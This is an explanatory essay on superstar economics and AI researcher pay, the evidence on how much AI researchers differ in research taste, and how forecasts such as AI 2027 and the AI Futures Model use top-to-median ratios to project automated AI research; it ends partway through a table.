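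Rosen's theory needs both features because, if two recordings by lesser violinists pleased listeners as much as one by the best, he could never charge more than the price of two. Epoch AI gives the example of the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics, where Usain Bolt finished 0.12 seconds ahead of the silver medallist. Two slower runners could not have combined to beat him. In Epoch AI's comparison of American pay, actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation, while truck drivers at the 90th percentile earn 1.4 times theirs. Actors may also differ more in ability than truck drivers do, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of market size.

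Economists still disagree about how much talent stars need. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, argues, against Rosen, that stars need not be more talented than other artists. People enjoy music more if they know it well and can discuss it with friends, so they listen to the same few artists, and luck may decide which ones. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, also challenges Rosen, but argues that small differences in quality may not produce large differences in earnings. If he is right, some large pay gaps come from large gaps in quality.

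### The best executive goes to the largest firm

Millions of people can share a recording, but a chief executive usually runs only one company. *The Difference That CEOs Make* (Terviö, 2008) and *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) explain executive pay with matching models, in which firms of different sizes compete for executives of different ability. An executive who adds 0.1% to a firm's value adds $40 million at a firm worth $40 billion but $10 million at one worth $10 billion, so the largest firm can outbid the others for the best executive.

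Suppose there are three firms, worth $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion, and three executives, Mo, Lee and Kim. Mo will work anywhere for $1 million. Any firm would be worth 0.1% more with Lee than with Mo, and 0.1% more with Kim than with Lee.

- The smallest firm would pay up to $10 million extra to have Lee instead of Mo, so the middle firm must pay Lee $11 million.
- The middle firm would pay up to $20 million extra to have Kim instead of Lee, so the largest firm must pay Kim $31 million.

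Kim earns 31 times as much as Mo, but a firm would be worth only 0.2% more with her than with Mo. If all three firms doubled in value, Kim's pay would rise to $61 million without any change in her ability. At the largest firm, she adds $40 million a year more than Lee would, but she earns less than that because her pay depends on what the second-largest firm would offer her.

Gabaix and Landier applied this reasoning to the 500 largest American companies. They assumed that a firm's value is inversely proportional to its rank and used earlier evidence that a firm eight times as large pays its chief executive about twice as much. The 250th largest firm was worth $25 billion, and the median pay of the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.34 million. From these figures they calculated that replacing the 250th firm's chief executive with the best one in the country for a year, at no extra salary,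 would raise the firm's value by 0.016%, or about $4 million. Yet the best chief executive would earn 6.3 times as much as the 250th.

A simpler argument gives an upper limit without most of these assumptions. If a firm worth $25 billion chooses not to hire someone who would cost $25 million more, it must expect that person to add less than 0.1% to its value. For a very large firm, even a tiny percentage can justify high pay, since 0.016% of a $500 billion company is $80 million (The Wilson Quarterly, 2008).

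Terviö reached a similar conclusion from CEO pay and market values at the 1,000 largest firms. Most of the variation in pay came from differences between the firms, and the differences in ability were small. Even so, Terviö (2007) estimated in the slides *Difference That CEOs Make* that scarce executive ability at those firms was worth $21 billion to $25 billion in total in 2004.

### Testing the theory

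Between 1980 and 2003, both the value of large American firms and the pay of their chief executives rose about sixfold. Matching models can account for this without any change in the executives' ability. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat later tested the link between firm value and pay on years outside the original data. They found that firm value fell 17% and pay fell 28% between 2007 and 2009, and that firm value rose 19% and pay rose 22% over the next two years.

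However, the theory does not fit every period or country. Gabaix and Landier acknowledge that American executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970 even though firms grew, and that Japanese executives' pay did not keep up with the boom in share prices in the 1980s. They suggest that Japanese companies, and American ones before 1970, may have promoted their own staff instead of competing for outsiders, which would have given larger firms less reason to pay more.

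A difference of 0.016% also seems too small to explain how much share prices move when chief executives die suddenly. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) covers 152 such deaths at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. Over the four days around the announcement, the share price fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth. Investors seem to have had good reasons for their reactions, because the companies whose shares did worst were later more likely to fail than similar companies, and those whose shares did best were less likely to.

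These results measure something different from Gabaix and Landier's 0.016%. A death removes one particular person for the rest of their time in the job, so its effect depends partly on how well that person suited the company. Gabaix and Landier estimated how much better the market *expects* the best executive to be than the 250th over one year, and they say that the true differences in talent are surely larger. Jenter and colleagues' results also show that pay is a poor guide to an individual's contribution. In many cases shareholders gained from the death of a well-paid executive, which would not happen if every firm had the right person at the right price.

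### A 1% better result on a $10 billion project

Suppose a company expects a project to be worth $10 billion, and that hiring one researcher, Ines, instead of another, Joel, would make it worth 1% more. That 1% is $100 million, so if Joel earns $1 million, the company would gain by hiring Ines for anything less than $101 million. On a $10 million project, the same 1% would be $100,000, and the company would gain only if Ines earned less than $1.1 million.

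Ines may not get the full $100 million. If Joel and four colleagues, each paid $1 million, could achieve the same result, the company would not pay Ines more than $5 million. Her pay therefore depends on her replacement number as well as the size of the project. If the company can't replace her with a team but the next-highest bidder's project is worth only $2 billion, that bidder would offer her at most $21 million, and the company only has to beat that offer. If several people were as good as Ines, they would compete and push her pay down further.

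### Pay at AI laboratories

Epoch AI argues that AI laboratories have both of Rosen's features. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and a few models serve them all, so one researcher's improvement can reach everyone. Hiring more researchers is also a poor substitute for hiring better ones, because laboratories lack the computing power to test every researcher's ideas.

Suppose a laboratory gives each senior researcher $200 million of computing time a year, and one researcher learns twice as much from it as the median researcher, who earns $1 million. To match her, the laboratory would need two median researchers and $400 million of computing time, or $402 million in total. She needs only $200 million of computing time, so the laboratory would save money by paying her any salary below $202 million. Someone twice as good as the median could therefore earn about 200 times as much. If computing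 time were almost free, the laboratory could replace her with two median researchers, and she would earn at most about twice the median salary.

Recruiters in China use similar arithmetic, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a commentary on AI salaries. They reason that training a leading model can cost more than $100 million, and that a top researcher who improves the training method may save computing power worth tens of millions.

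Epoch AI's rough estimates of annual pay range from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a superstar, a ratio of about 600. Most researchers at leading laboratories earn around $1 million, so superstars earn about 30 times as much as their colleagues. The postdoctoral estimate comes from a government report, the estimate for typical OpenAI researchers from a salary website, and the superstar estimate from news reports, so the superstar figure is the least certain. The ratio of 600 also compares a university trainee with an employee of a rich company.

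### What companies have offered

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta's Andrew Bosworth told employees some new hires had received offers of that size, but as total compensation, not a signing bonus. *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타* reports that Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus. So Meta seems to have made some offers worth $100 million, but the evidence for signing bonuses of that size is weak.

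WIRED, quoted in Siegler's *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, reported that Meta had offered packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and had made at least ten such offers to OpenAI staff. Fortune (2025) gives the same maximum. A $300 million package averages $75 million a year, so the reported figure can differ by a factor of up to four depending on whether it is the total, the first year or the average.

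Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models, would receive $200 million over several years, and another report puts the sum at more than $200 million. Matt Deitke, aged 24, received about $250 million in stock and cash over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year, according to a New York Times report relayed by Storyboard18. Kanchwala (2025), in *Meta Offers ₹2,182 Crore To 24-Year-Old AI Genius*, reports that Deitke had already turned down $125 million.

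| Offer by Meta in 2025 | Sum | Period | Form | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing bonuses for OpenAI staff | $100 million | On joining | Bonus | Altman's claim; Meta disputed it |
| Packages for OpenAI staff | Up to $300 million | Four years, over $100 million in the first | Not specified | Press report |
| Pang | $200 million or more | Several years | Not specified | Press report |
| Deitke | About $250 million | Four years, up to $100 million in the first | Stock and cash, split not specified | Press report |
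| Scale AI, a supplier of training data | $14.3 billion | One payment | Purchase of 49% of the company | Completed investment |

When Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Scale AI, Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang and some of his staff joined Meta. That money should not count as their pay, because it bought part of a company with its own business.

Reports of 2026 pay for top AI talent in China differ widely. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts annual packages for elite specialists at up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million). Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* (2026) reports that a few people on each company's model team receive more than 100 million yuan, while ordinary researchers earn 2 million to 3 million. Much of this pay is not cash. In Ginger River Review's *What China's AI Talent Market Is Paying For*, a recruiter says that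 the 3 million yuan packages for some new PhDs usually combine salary, bonuses, and options or shares, and that most people still earn 300,000 to 500,000 yuan a year in cash.

Stock is hard to compare with salary because its value can double or halve before the researcher can sell it, and researchers who leave early usually give up part of it. Options in a private company are even harder to value because they may end up worth nothing.

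### Rivals, secrets, followers and prizes

An employer may pay a researcher more than she would produce for it, to keep her from joining a competitor. Suppose she would add $30 million a year to her laboratory's profits, and her move to a rival would also cost the laboratory $20 million in lost customers. The laboratory would then pay up to $50 million to keep her. Seerning argues that companies set their bids this way, by asking what they would lose if a rival hired the person.

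Large prizes raise salary offers further. Epoch AI describes a race to automate much of human labour, with a possible prize of tens of trillions of dollars a year. If winning were worth just $1 trillion, a researcher who raised a laboratory's chance of winning by one in ten thousand would be worth $100 million to it. Much of that gain could come at a rival's expense, so her pay could far exceed her value to society.

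A few generous employers can also raise everyone's pay. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if a tenth of firms decide to pay their chief executives twice as much as similar firms do, the pay of all chief executives roughly doubles. If a tenth decide to pay half as much, pay falls by only 9%. These numbers may not apply to AI, because the model describes hundreds of firms and only a few companies build leading AI models. But Meta's offers could have had a similar effect. OpenAI made counter-offers and revised its pay.

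Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Wallstreetcn describes companies as buying "recipes", meaning how large to make a model, how to mix its training data, and which training methods work. If a laboratory has spent $50 million discovering that a promising method fails, anyone who was on the team, including its median member, could save a rival that sum. A second hire from the same team would save the rival nothing more, even if they were just as able. Very few people have this experience, because few companies can afford the computers needed to gain it. One Chinese recruiter estimates that only about 200 people in the country can lead the training of a very large model. Others might do as well if they had the chance.

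A well-known researcher may also bring colleagues. After Pang left Apple for Meta, at least three members of his team of 50 to 60 moved there too. In China, nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's main AI research team within a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. We can't tell from these moves who followed whom, since the new employer may have approached each person separately. But a laboratory that expects a researcher to attract three others may reasonably pay her more for that, even if her own work is no better than theirs. Some highly paid researchers also manage teams, so part of their pay is for making other people productive.

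Pay can also be a prize for coming first. Lazear and Rosen (1981) note in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, although his skills can't have tripled that day. They suggest that the president's salary motivates everyone below him who hopes to get the job. Such prizes suit work where it is easier to see who did better than to measure by how much.

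In their model, two equally able workers build up their skills, and then luck also affects their output. The employer fixes a winner's prize and a loser's prize in advance. A wider gap makes both workers invest more in their skills, but too wide a gap leads them to spend more on skills than the extra output is worth. If luck follows a bell curve and workers do not mind risk, the best gap is

winner's pay − loser's pay = 2√π × standard deviation of luck ≈ 3.5 × standard deviation of luck

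where luck is measured in dollars of output. If each worker produces $1 million on average and luck has a standard deviation of $300,000, the winner should get $1.53 million and the loser $0.47 million. The winner earns more than three times as much as someone of exactly the same ability. The more luck there is in the work, the larger the gap has to be, because extra effort then has less influence on who wins.

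Tournaments probably explain promotions within a laboratory better than offers to outsiders. Meta gains little from rewarding someone for effort already made at Apple. A $250 million package may encourage students to work harder, but every laboratory that later hires them shares the benefit.

### What pay reveals about productivity

When a company chooses a researcher who costs $60 million a year over one who costs $1 million, it presumably expects the first to be worth at least $59 million more. Converting that difference into a ratio of ability requires knowing how much money is at stake, because $59 million is 0.6% of a $10 billion project but 59% of a $100 million one. The difference also includes the value of any secrets the researcher brings, any colleagues who follow, and any harm to rivals. The employer may also have misjudged the person.

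Some changes in pay are too fast for ability to explain. Meta doubled its offer to Deitke after he refused the first one. According to Wallstreetcn, the pay that an ordinary Chinese AI researcher would accept rose from about 1 million yuan to about 2 million in a year, and one researcher's pay tripled when he changed employers. A study that used salaries to measure productivity would get different results before and after these raises, though nobody suggests that the researchers became two or three times as productive.

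Similar pay also doesn't mean similar productivity, since professors on the same university salary scale can differ enormously in what they publish.

Pay is more reliable for ranking people than for measuring how far apart they are. If several laboratories bid for the same two researchers at the same time, for the same kind of job, and all offer one of them more, they probably expect her to be more valuable. Even this ranking reflects expectations, and the laboratory that hires her may not keep her long enough to find out whether it was right. 宁明亮Seerning cites figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in one year and lost 785.

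## How much do AI researchers differ from one another?

Forecasts of automated AI research depend on how much better the best AI researchers are than ordinary ones, especially at research taste. Research taste is skill at choosing directions and experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results. AI companies keep much of their work secret, so outsiders cannot see what each employee contributes. The direct evidence consists of two small surveys, the history of one public contest, and a few tests in which researchers judged ideas or planned experiments.

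### Two surveys

For *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research at the company would go if everyone there were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median person. Eight people answered between November 2024 and March 2025, and the median answer was 6.25 times. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering, the median was 3.25 times. Before seeing the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 times for the overall difference. Elsewhere in the forecast they give the overall figure as about 6.5 and as about 6.

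Eight answers are too few to estimate a median precisely. Even if the eight were a random sample of researchers at these companies, a 93% confidence interval for the median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest, and the forecast does not list the individual answers. The sample was also far from random, since friends of people who expect very fast AI progress may share their views. One of the forecasters, discussing what seems to be the same survey, later said that at least two respondents appeared not to understand the difference between speeding up researchers' labour and speeding up research as a whole.

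That distinction matters because the question compares whole companies. If a company's progress is proportional to the quality of its staff, an answer of 6.25 means that the best person is 6.25 times as productive as the median one. But if better people act like extra people, and each extra person adds less than the last (λ = 0.5, as in the earlier examples), the best person would have to be 39 times as productive as the median (6.25²) for the company to move 6.25 times as fast. Or the answer could overstate how much individuals differ, because excellent colleagues improve one another's work, and a company full of them might gain more per person than one of them would add to an ordinary team.

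The question also doesn't specify how rare "the best" is. In a lognormal distribution, the best of 100 people is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the median on a log scale, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. The answer of 3.25 for taste would imply a log spread σ of 0.47 in a group of 100 and 0.36 in a group of 1,000. These happen to match the lasting spreads in programming speed among Nichols's students and Jørgensen's Norwegian professionals. The overall answer of 6.25 would imply 0.73 and 0.57 for the same group sizes, close to the lower end of the range for papers in leading journals.

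All these ratios use the median employee of a leading laboratory as the baseline. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this employee has at least three times the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly ten times. The laboratory's best researcher would then have 10 to 33 times the taste of the worldwide median. They also cite salaries as a sign that taste varies widely, but pay can differ far more than ability.

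*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* used a later survey, with 12 respondents, to examine whether taste rises by the same proportion with each standard deviation, as it would in a lognormal distribution. It calculated from the answers how much taste rises per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top, and divided this by the rise per standard deviation between the median and the top. The results informed its model, though it says that only some of the model's parameter values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

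Suppose a respondent thinks the best of 1,000 researchers has four times the taste of the median. If taste is lognormally distributed, the 90th-percentile researcher has 1.7 times the median's taste, and the developers' ratio is 1. If the respondent instead puts the 90th percentile at only 1.3 times the median, most of the rise comes near the top and the ratio is about 1.3. The median ratio in the survey was 1.01 for a population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for 100.

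The typical answer fits a lognormal distribution between the median and the top. But the check uses only three points on the curve, and respondents who picture a smooth curve will give answers that fit one. One of the developers warned against relying heavily on the result.

### Records in a public contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight specialised chips. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, studied the contest's history in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

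The 36 contributors set an average of 2.1 records each, and each record made training about 4.6% faster on average. METR's study does not break down the records or the gains by person, so these averages don't show how much the contributors differ. Each has at least one record, but the other 41 records could be spread across many people or belong almost entirely to one.

Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because early contributors had an easier task than later ones. Most of the first 20 records applied techniques that researchers already knew, so early entrants could make large gains with little effort. Record 12 gave a 30% speedup, mainly by switching to a newly released software feature. People who joined later had to work harder for smaller gains, and a third of the later records relied on ideas that originated in the contest.

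METR also sorted the records by the depth of the idea behind each one. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as updating a software library or adjusting a training schedule, together made training about 21 times as fast. Deeper ideas contributed a further factor of about 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, nearly 90% of the progress therefore came from work that may not have needed exceptional insight, which suggests that a group of competent people could have replaced the best contributor for most of it.

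However, the third record introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which developers have since used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Muon may be worth more to the field than the other 76 records combined. Its main inventor could look ordinary or extraordinary, depending on whether we count records, minutes saved or later use.

The contest also leaves out everyone who tried but never set a record. If they outnumber the 36, the median is zero, as it was for startup founders. The contributors chose to take part, nobody knows how many hours each spent, and some researchers at leading companies may have kept their best ideas for their employers. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human. METR adds that techniques that help a small model may not help a large one.

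### Do experts agree about which research is good?

If research taste is a single skill, people who have a lot of it should tend to prefer the same projects. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected evidence on this at the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme while developing *TASTE*, a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals. They used an AI model to write 135 AI safety research proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of the ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first working alone and then revising their scores after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

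At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not help. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, and it rose further when the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart. The final test contains 92 such pairs. Experts' accuracy on it is about 77%, but "accuracy" here means agreement with another researcher, since nobody carried out the proposals. Baig and colleagues also report 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

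The agreement rate gives a rough idea of how often each researcher is right, if one proposal in each pair really is better. Suppose that everyone picks the better one with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

| Judgements in Baig and colleagues' data | Agreement with other researchers | Implied chance p of picking the better proposal |
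|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| Strong confidence, same prompt, scores at least two points apart (fewer than 20 pairs) | 83% | 91% |
| Final test of 92 pairs | 77% | 87% |

Low agreement is therefore compatible with some skill, and also with large differences in skill. If ten researchers each pick the better of two proposals 58% of the time, any two of them agree about 51% of the time. If nine of them pick it 55% of the time and the tenth 90% of the time, the average agreement is also about 51%, so the overall agreement rate is not enough to tell whether the researchers are equally skilled or one is far better than the rest.

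The recorded discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 37% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing, did not know about earlier work or was unsure how closely the proposal had to answer its prompt. In another 23%, the two researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new problems. In those cases one of them may have had better taste, and an experiment could show which. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and ease differently, and the remaining 19% had other causes.

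Disagreements about how much weight to give a project's different qualities are the hardest to fit into a single measure of taste. Suppose Ravi prefers risky projects that could matter a great deal, and Elena prefers projects that will almost certainly produce a result. Each would score badly on a test based on the other's preferences, though neither is necessarily worse at research. A laboratory might want both, and a ratio between their tastes would depend on the laboratory's goals.

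Taste may also consist of several skills. *TastyBench*, a 2025 attempt to test AI models' research taste, separates strategic taste (choosing problems) from tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting results). It leaves open how closely the two are related, which greatly affects the top-to-median ratio. With a σ of 0.4 for each skill, and overall taste equal to their product, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 5.7 times the median's taste if the skills are unrelated, and about 12 times if every researcher ranks the same on both.

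The ten researchers may not represent the field, and they sometimes judged proposals outside their speciality. One of the developers of *TASTE* said that the two people behind each judgement spent less than an hour on it. Researchers choosing their own next project would normally take longer and know more about the subject, so the test may understate how well experienced people can recognise a good idea.

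### Predicting results and citations

A better test would compare researchers' judgements with what happened. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) recruited five researchers for each of five topics in language processing and asked them to predict which of two research ideas would perform better. The majority vote of the five was right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Yet the researchers' agreement with one another was 75.1%, similar to that of peer reviewers at a leading AI conference. They seem to have shared beliefs about what makes a good idea, but those beliefs did not predict which idea performed better.

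This weakens the previous section's estimate of accuracy from agreement, which assumed that researchers make their mistakes independently. Researchers who have read the same papers and follow the same fashion can agree often and still be wrong. For the same reason, high agreement on *TASTE* would not prove that the experts were right.

The best researcher on each topic did better, with an average accuracy of 60.0%. Some of their lead is luck, because the study picked the best researchers using the same questions on which it then scored them. The lead therefore doesn't establish that only a few people have real taste. If each topic had 25 questions and all five researchers guessed at random, the highest of the five scores would average about 62%. With 50 questions, it would average about 58%. Separating skill from luck would require testing the best researchers on new questions. The researchers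 also spent only about nine minutes on each prediction.

*TastyBench* uses citations instead of expert judgments to measure a project's value. Its developers started with 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning (rewarding them for good answers). They narrowed these to 38 and ranked them by how quickly each gained citations over its first 15 months. Then they gave AI models short descriptions of the papers' ideas, without the results, and tested whether the models could reproduce the ranking. All the models did about equally badly.

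No human researcher took the test, so it cannot show how much researchers differ, or even whether any of them could do well on it. The developers point out other weaknesses. Citation velocity was closely related to total citations, and may reflect the authors' fame or access to computing power more than the quality of the idea. All 38 papers had at least 20 citations, so the test doesn't measure the ability to spot ideas that will fail. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, luck accounts for most of the variation in citations between single papers, so even a researcher with excellent taste might rank the papers poorly.

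### Measuring taste in computing time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), a test of AI models, defines one part of research taste in a way that could show how many times more of it one person has than another. Participants plan experiments on a set problem and interpret the results, but the same AI system writes and runs the code for every participant, so coding ability does not count. If one researcher needs 40 hours on a single powerful chip to reach a certain score and another needs 20, the second has twice the experimental taste. This matches what forecasters mean when they say that better taste lets a laboratory learn more from the same computing power.

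Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt served as the expert baseline. The main results therefore compare AI models with the best of about three people rather than with the median expert. If taste has a σ between 0.36 and 0.47, as the survey answers imply, the best of three is typically 1.3 to 1.5 times as good as the median. The best AI model was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so its lead over a median expert in this group would be larger.

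The test covers only the tactical side of taste, because the problems are fixed. The ratio may also change with the amount of computing time, just as the gap between two professors can change with their funding.

Separating lasting skill from luck would require testing each person on several tasks, as in Nichols's study of programmers. If 100 researchers did ten tasks each, the 1,000 attempts could take 40,000 hours of computing time under the limits in *TasteVal*, and each attempt could last up to five days.

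## What top-to-median ratios do forecasts of automated AI research assume?

To forecast how much AI systems as good as the best human researchers would speed up research, a forecaster has to assume how much better those researchers are than the rest. The main published forecasts put the top-to-median ratio at about 3 to 6, but the ratio matters much more in some formulas than in others. In AI 2027, doubling the ratio would raise one predicted speed-up by about 40% and quadruple another.

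### How 6.25 becomes a 25-fold speed-up

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the effect of AI on research with a progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 5, a company using AI improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in five weeks without AI, given the same computing power. They forecast a multiplier of 5 for AI that codes better than the best engineers, and 25 for a "superhuman AI researcher". This second system does the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has researchers.

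They get to 25 by changing an imaginary company one step at a time.

| Change to the company | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | Informal polls about working with less computing power |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 | Judgement |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | The survey answer of 6.25 |
| The workers are nearly identical, so they share blind spots | About 0.5 | Guess |
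| All four together | 26 (90% interval 8 to 139) | |

The first multiplier is far below 30 because people who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own time. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a tenfold cut in computing power would reduce researchers to 40% of their usual pace, and extend this to 22% for a thirtyfold cut. (Their formula actually gives 26%, which would make the multiplier nearly 8.)

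The survey's 6.25 is the gain over a company of median people. A real company already employs its best people, so it has less to gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a real company would get half of the 6.25-fold gain, and they take the half on a logarithmic scale, which means taking the square root:

√6.25 = 2.5

The total of 25 is not very sensitive to the survey because the top-to-median ratio enters only as a square root. Their guess before the survey was a ratio of 4, which would have given a total of about 21, and a ratio of 10 would have given about 33. Uncertainty in the multiplier for extra workers, which has a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6, affects the total more.

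They also reached 24 another way. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies had estimated how much faster AI would advance if each person at their company had 30 copies working 30 times as fast. Their answers averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this, because they think only about half of current progress comes from software, and then multiplied by 2.5. They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, but both use the same 2.5, so the agreement is no evidence that the ratio is right. A third method, which multiplied separate guesses for each way AI could help, gave 417, which they thought was too high.

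### How 25 becomes 250

The next milestone, the "superintelligent AI researcher", is defined as an AI whose lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median, on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher is r times as good as the median, this AI is r² times as good as the best researcher and r³ times as good as the median.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that engineering will no longer hold research back by this stage, so they use the survey's answer for research taste alone, 3.25. Squaring it gives about 10, and multiplying that by 25 gives 250. With the overall ratio of 6.25, the same calculation would have given nearly 1,000.

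The amount of research needed to get there does not depend on the ratio. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a company has done the equivalent of 10 years of human research when its AI matches its median researcher, and 15 years when its AI matches its best. Total effort therefore grows 1.5-fold over one median-to-best gap. Two more gaps bring it to 15 × 1.5², or about 34 years, so the company needs 19 more. The ratio only determines how quickly AI does that research. If research starts at 25 times human speed and accelerates steadily to 250 times, those 19 years of research take about 0.3 years.

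For artificial superintelligence, the last milestone, the baseline is the median professional in the whole field instead of the median employee of one company. Kokotajlo and Lifland's lower guess is that the company's median researcher has three times the taste of the field's. The best human's lead over the median is then three times as large, and an AI two such gaps beyond the best human is 9 times (3²) further ahead. If the company's median researcher has ten times the taste of the field's, the factor is 100. The choice of baseline can therefore matter more than the survey answer.

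### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note to their forecast that pointed readers to a revamped version, the AI Futures Model. It treats research taste as a separate quantity:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is how many experiments a laboratory can run, and it depends on coding labour and computing power. In this formula, doubling taste doubles research effort. Doubling the number of coders multiplies effective coding labour by only about 1.4 (2^0.5), and limited computing power reduces the benefit further.

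The model assumes that human taste is lognormally distributed. The median researcher has a taste of 1 and the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 (the source of that figure in the earlier examples), so σ is about 0.42. A laboratory's taste is the average over its staff, which starts at about 1.09. AI systems replace any humans whose taste is worse than theirs. If each AI takes over the job of the person it replaces, AI with median taste raises the laboratory's average to about 1.23, a gain of 12%. AI at the 99th percentile raises it to about 2.7, nearly two and a half times the starting level.

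AI taste rises with effective compute, meaning the computing power that today's methods would need to train an equally capable model. Each tenfold increase in effective compute raises AI taste by the same number of standard deviations on the human scale. Better taste in turn leads to better software, which raises effective compute and so improves taste again.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on two numbers. One, m, is how many times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. The other, β, measures how much harder further progress becomes as software improves. If taste is the only thing improving, then

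length of each doubling of research speed ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(β/m − 1)

With median values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before, so taste alone does not produce an accelerating explosion. In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings, m is larger than β and the doublings get shorter. In AI 2027, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. The developers attribute most of the change from AI 2027 to a lower estimate of how quickly AI taste improves, since both forecasts assume similar gaps between human researchers.

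Their forecasts have since moved towards earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The project's next update reported slightly shorter timelines, an improved model and more confidence in the results. In the newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports a further update towards shorter timelines, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than the forecasters' own estimate.

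### Nine standard deviations above the median

Thomas Kwa, who later built a simpler model of his own, questioned what happens when the AI Futures Model goes beyond the human range. If the best human is about three standard deviations above the median and has 3.7 times the median's taste, an AI nine standard deviations above the median has

3.7^(9/3) = 3.7³ ≈ 50

times the median's taste. (The exact position of the 99.9th percentile is 3.09 standard deviations, which gives 45.) Nine standard deviations is three median-to-best gaps, so this is also roughly where the model puts a superintelligent AI researcher. Kwa said he had no idea whether someone that far above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good.

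One of the developers replied that the model includes limits on taste, so taste grows more slowly than this at very high levels, and that the formula is a good approximation near the human range. The developer cited the 12-person survey, which supports the formula up to about three standard deviations but can't show what happens at nine.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argued in AI 2027 that research taste can improve well beyond that of the best humans. They saw no sign that returns to taste diminish sharply near the top of the human range, and thought it would be a coincidence if the best person alive were close to the limit. They guessed that the best researcher across a thousand or a million Earths might have ten times the taste of the best researcher today.

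A lognormal distribution with the spread implied by their survey predicts less than this. The best of 2 million researchers is typically about 5 standard deviations above the median, and the best of a million times as many is about 7.2 above. With σ between 0.36 and 0.47, the extra 2.2 standard deviations make the best of the larger group only two to three times as good as the best of the smaller one. The power law that Petersen and colleagues fitted to the most prolific *Nature* authors would make the best of the larger group nearly 3,000 times as good. Nobody has enough data on the far tail of research taste to choose between the two distributions.

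### Do the best researchers raise the average or set the direction?

Kwa also objected to treating a laboratory's taste as the mean over its staff, which implies that the top 0.3% of researchers contribute only about 1% of it. He thought they contribute more, because they can set research directions for everyone else. The developer agreed that the mean was a simplification and said the team had planned to replace it but ran out of time. The developer expected a more faithful version to be complicated, because it would have to model how much computing power each person and each AI gets for experiments. The model also leaves out any benefit from combining human taste with AI taste.

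The choice affects how much a laboratory gains from AI that matches its best researcher. The table uses a ratio of 3.7 throughout and shows how the laboratory's taste would change if everyone had the median researcher's taste or the best researcher's.

| How staff determine the laboratory's taste | Everyone at the median | Everyone as good as the best |
|---|---|---|
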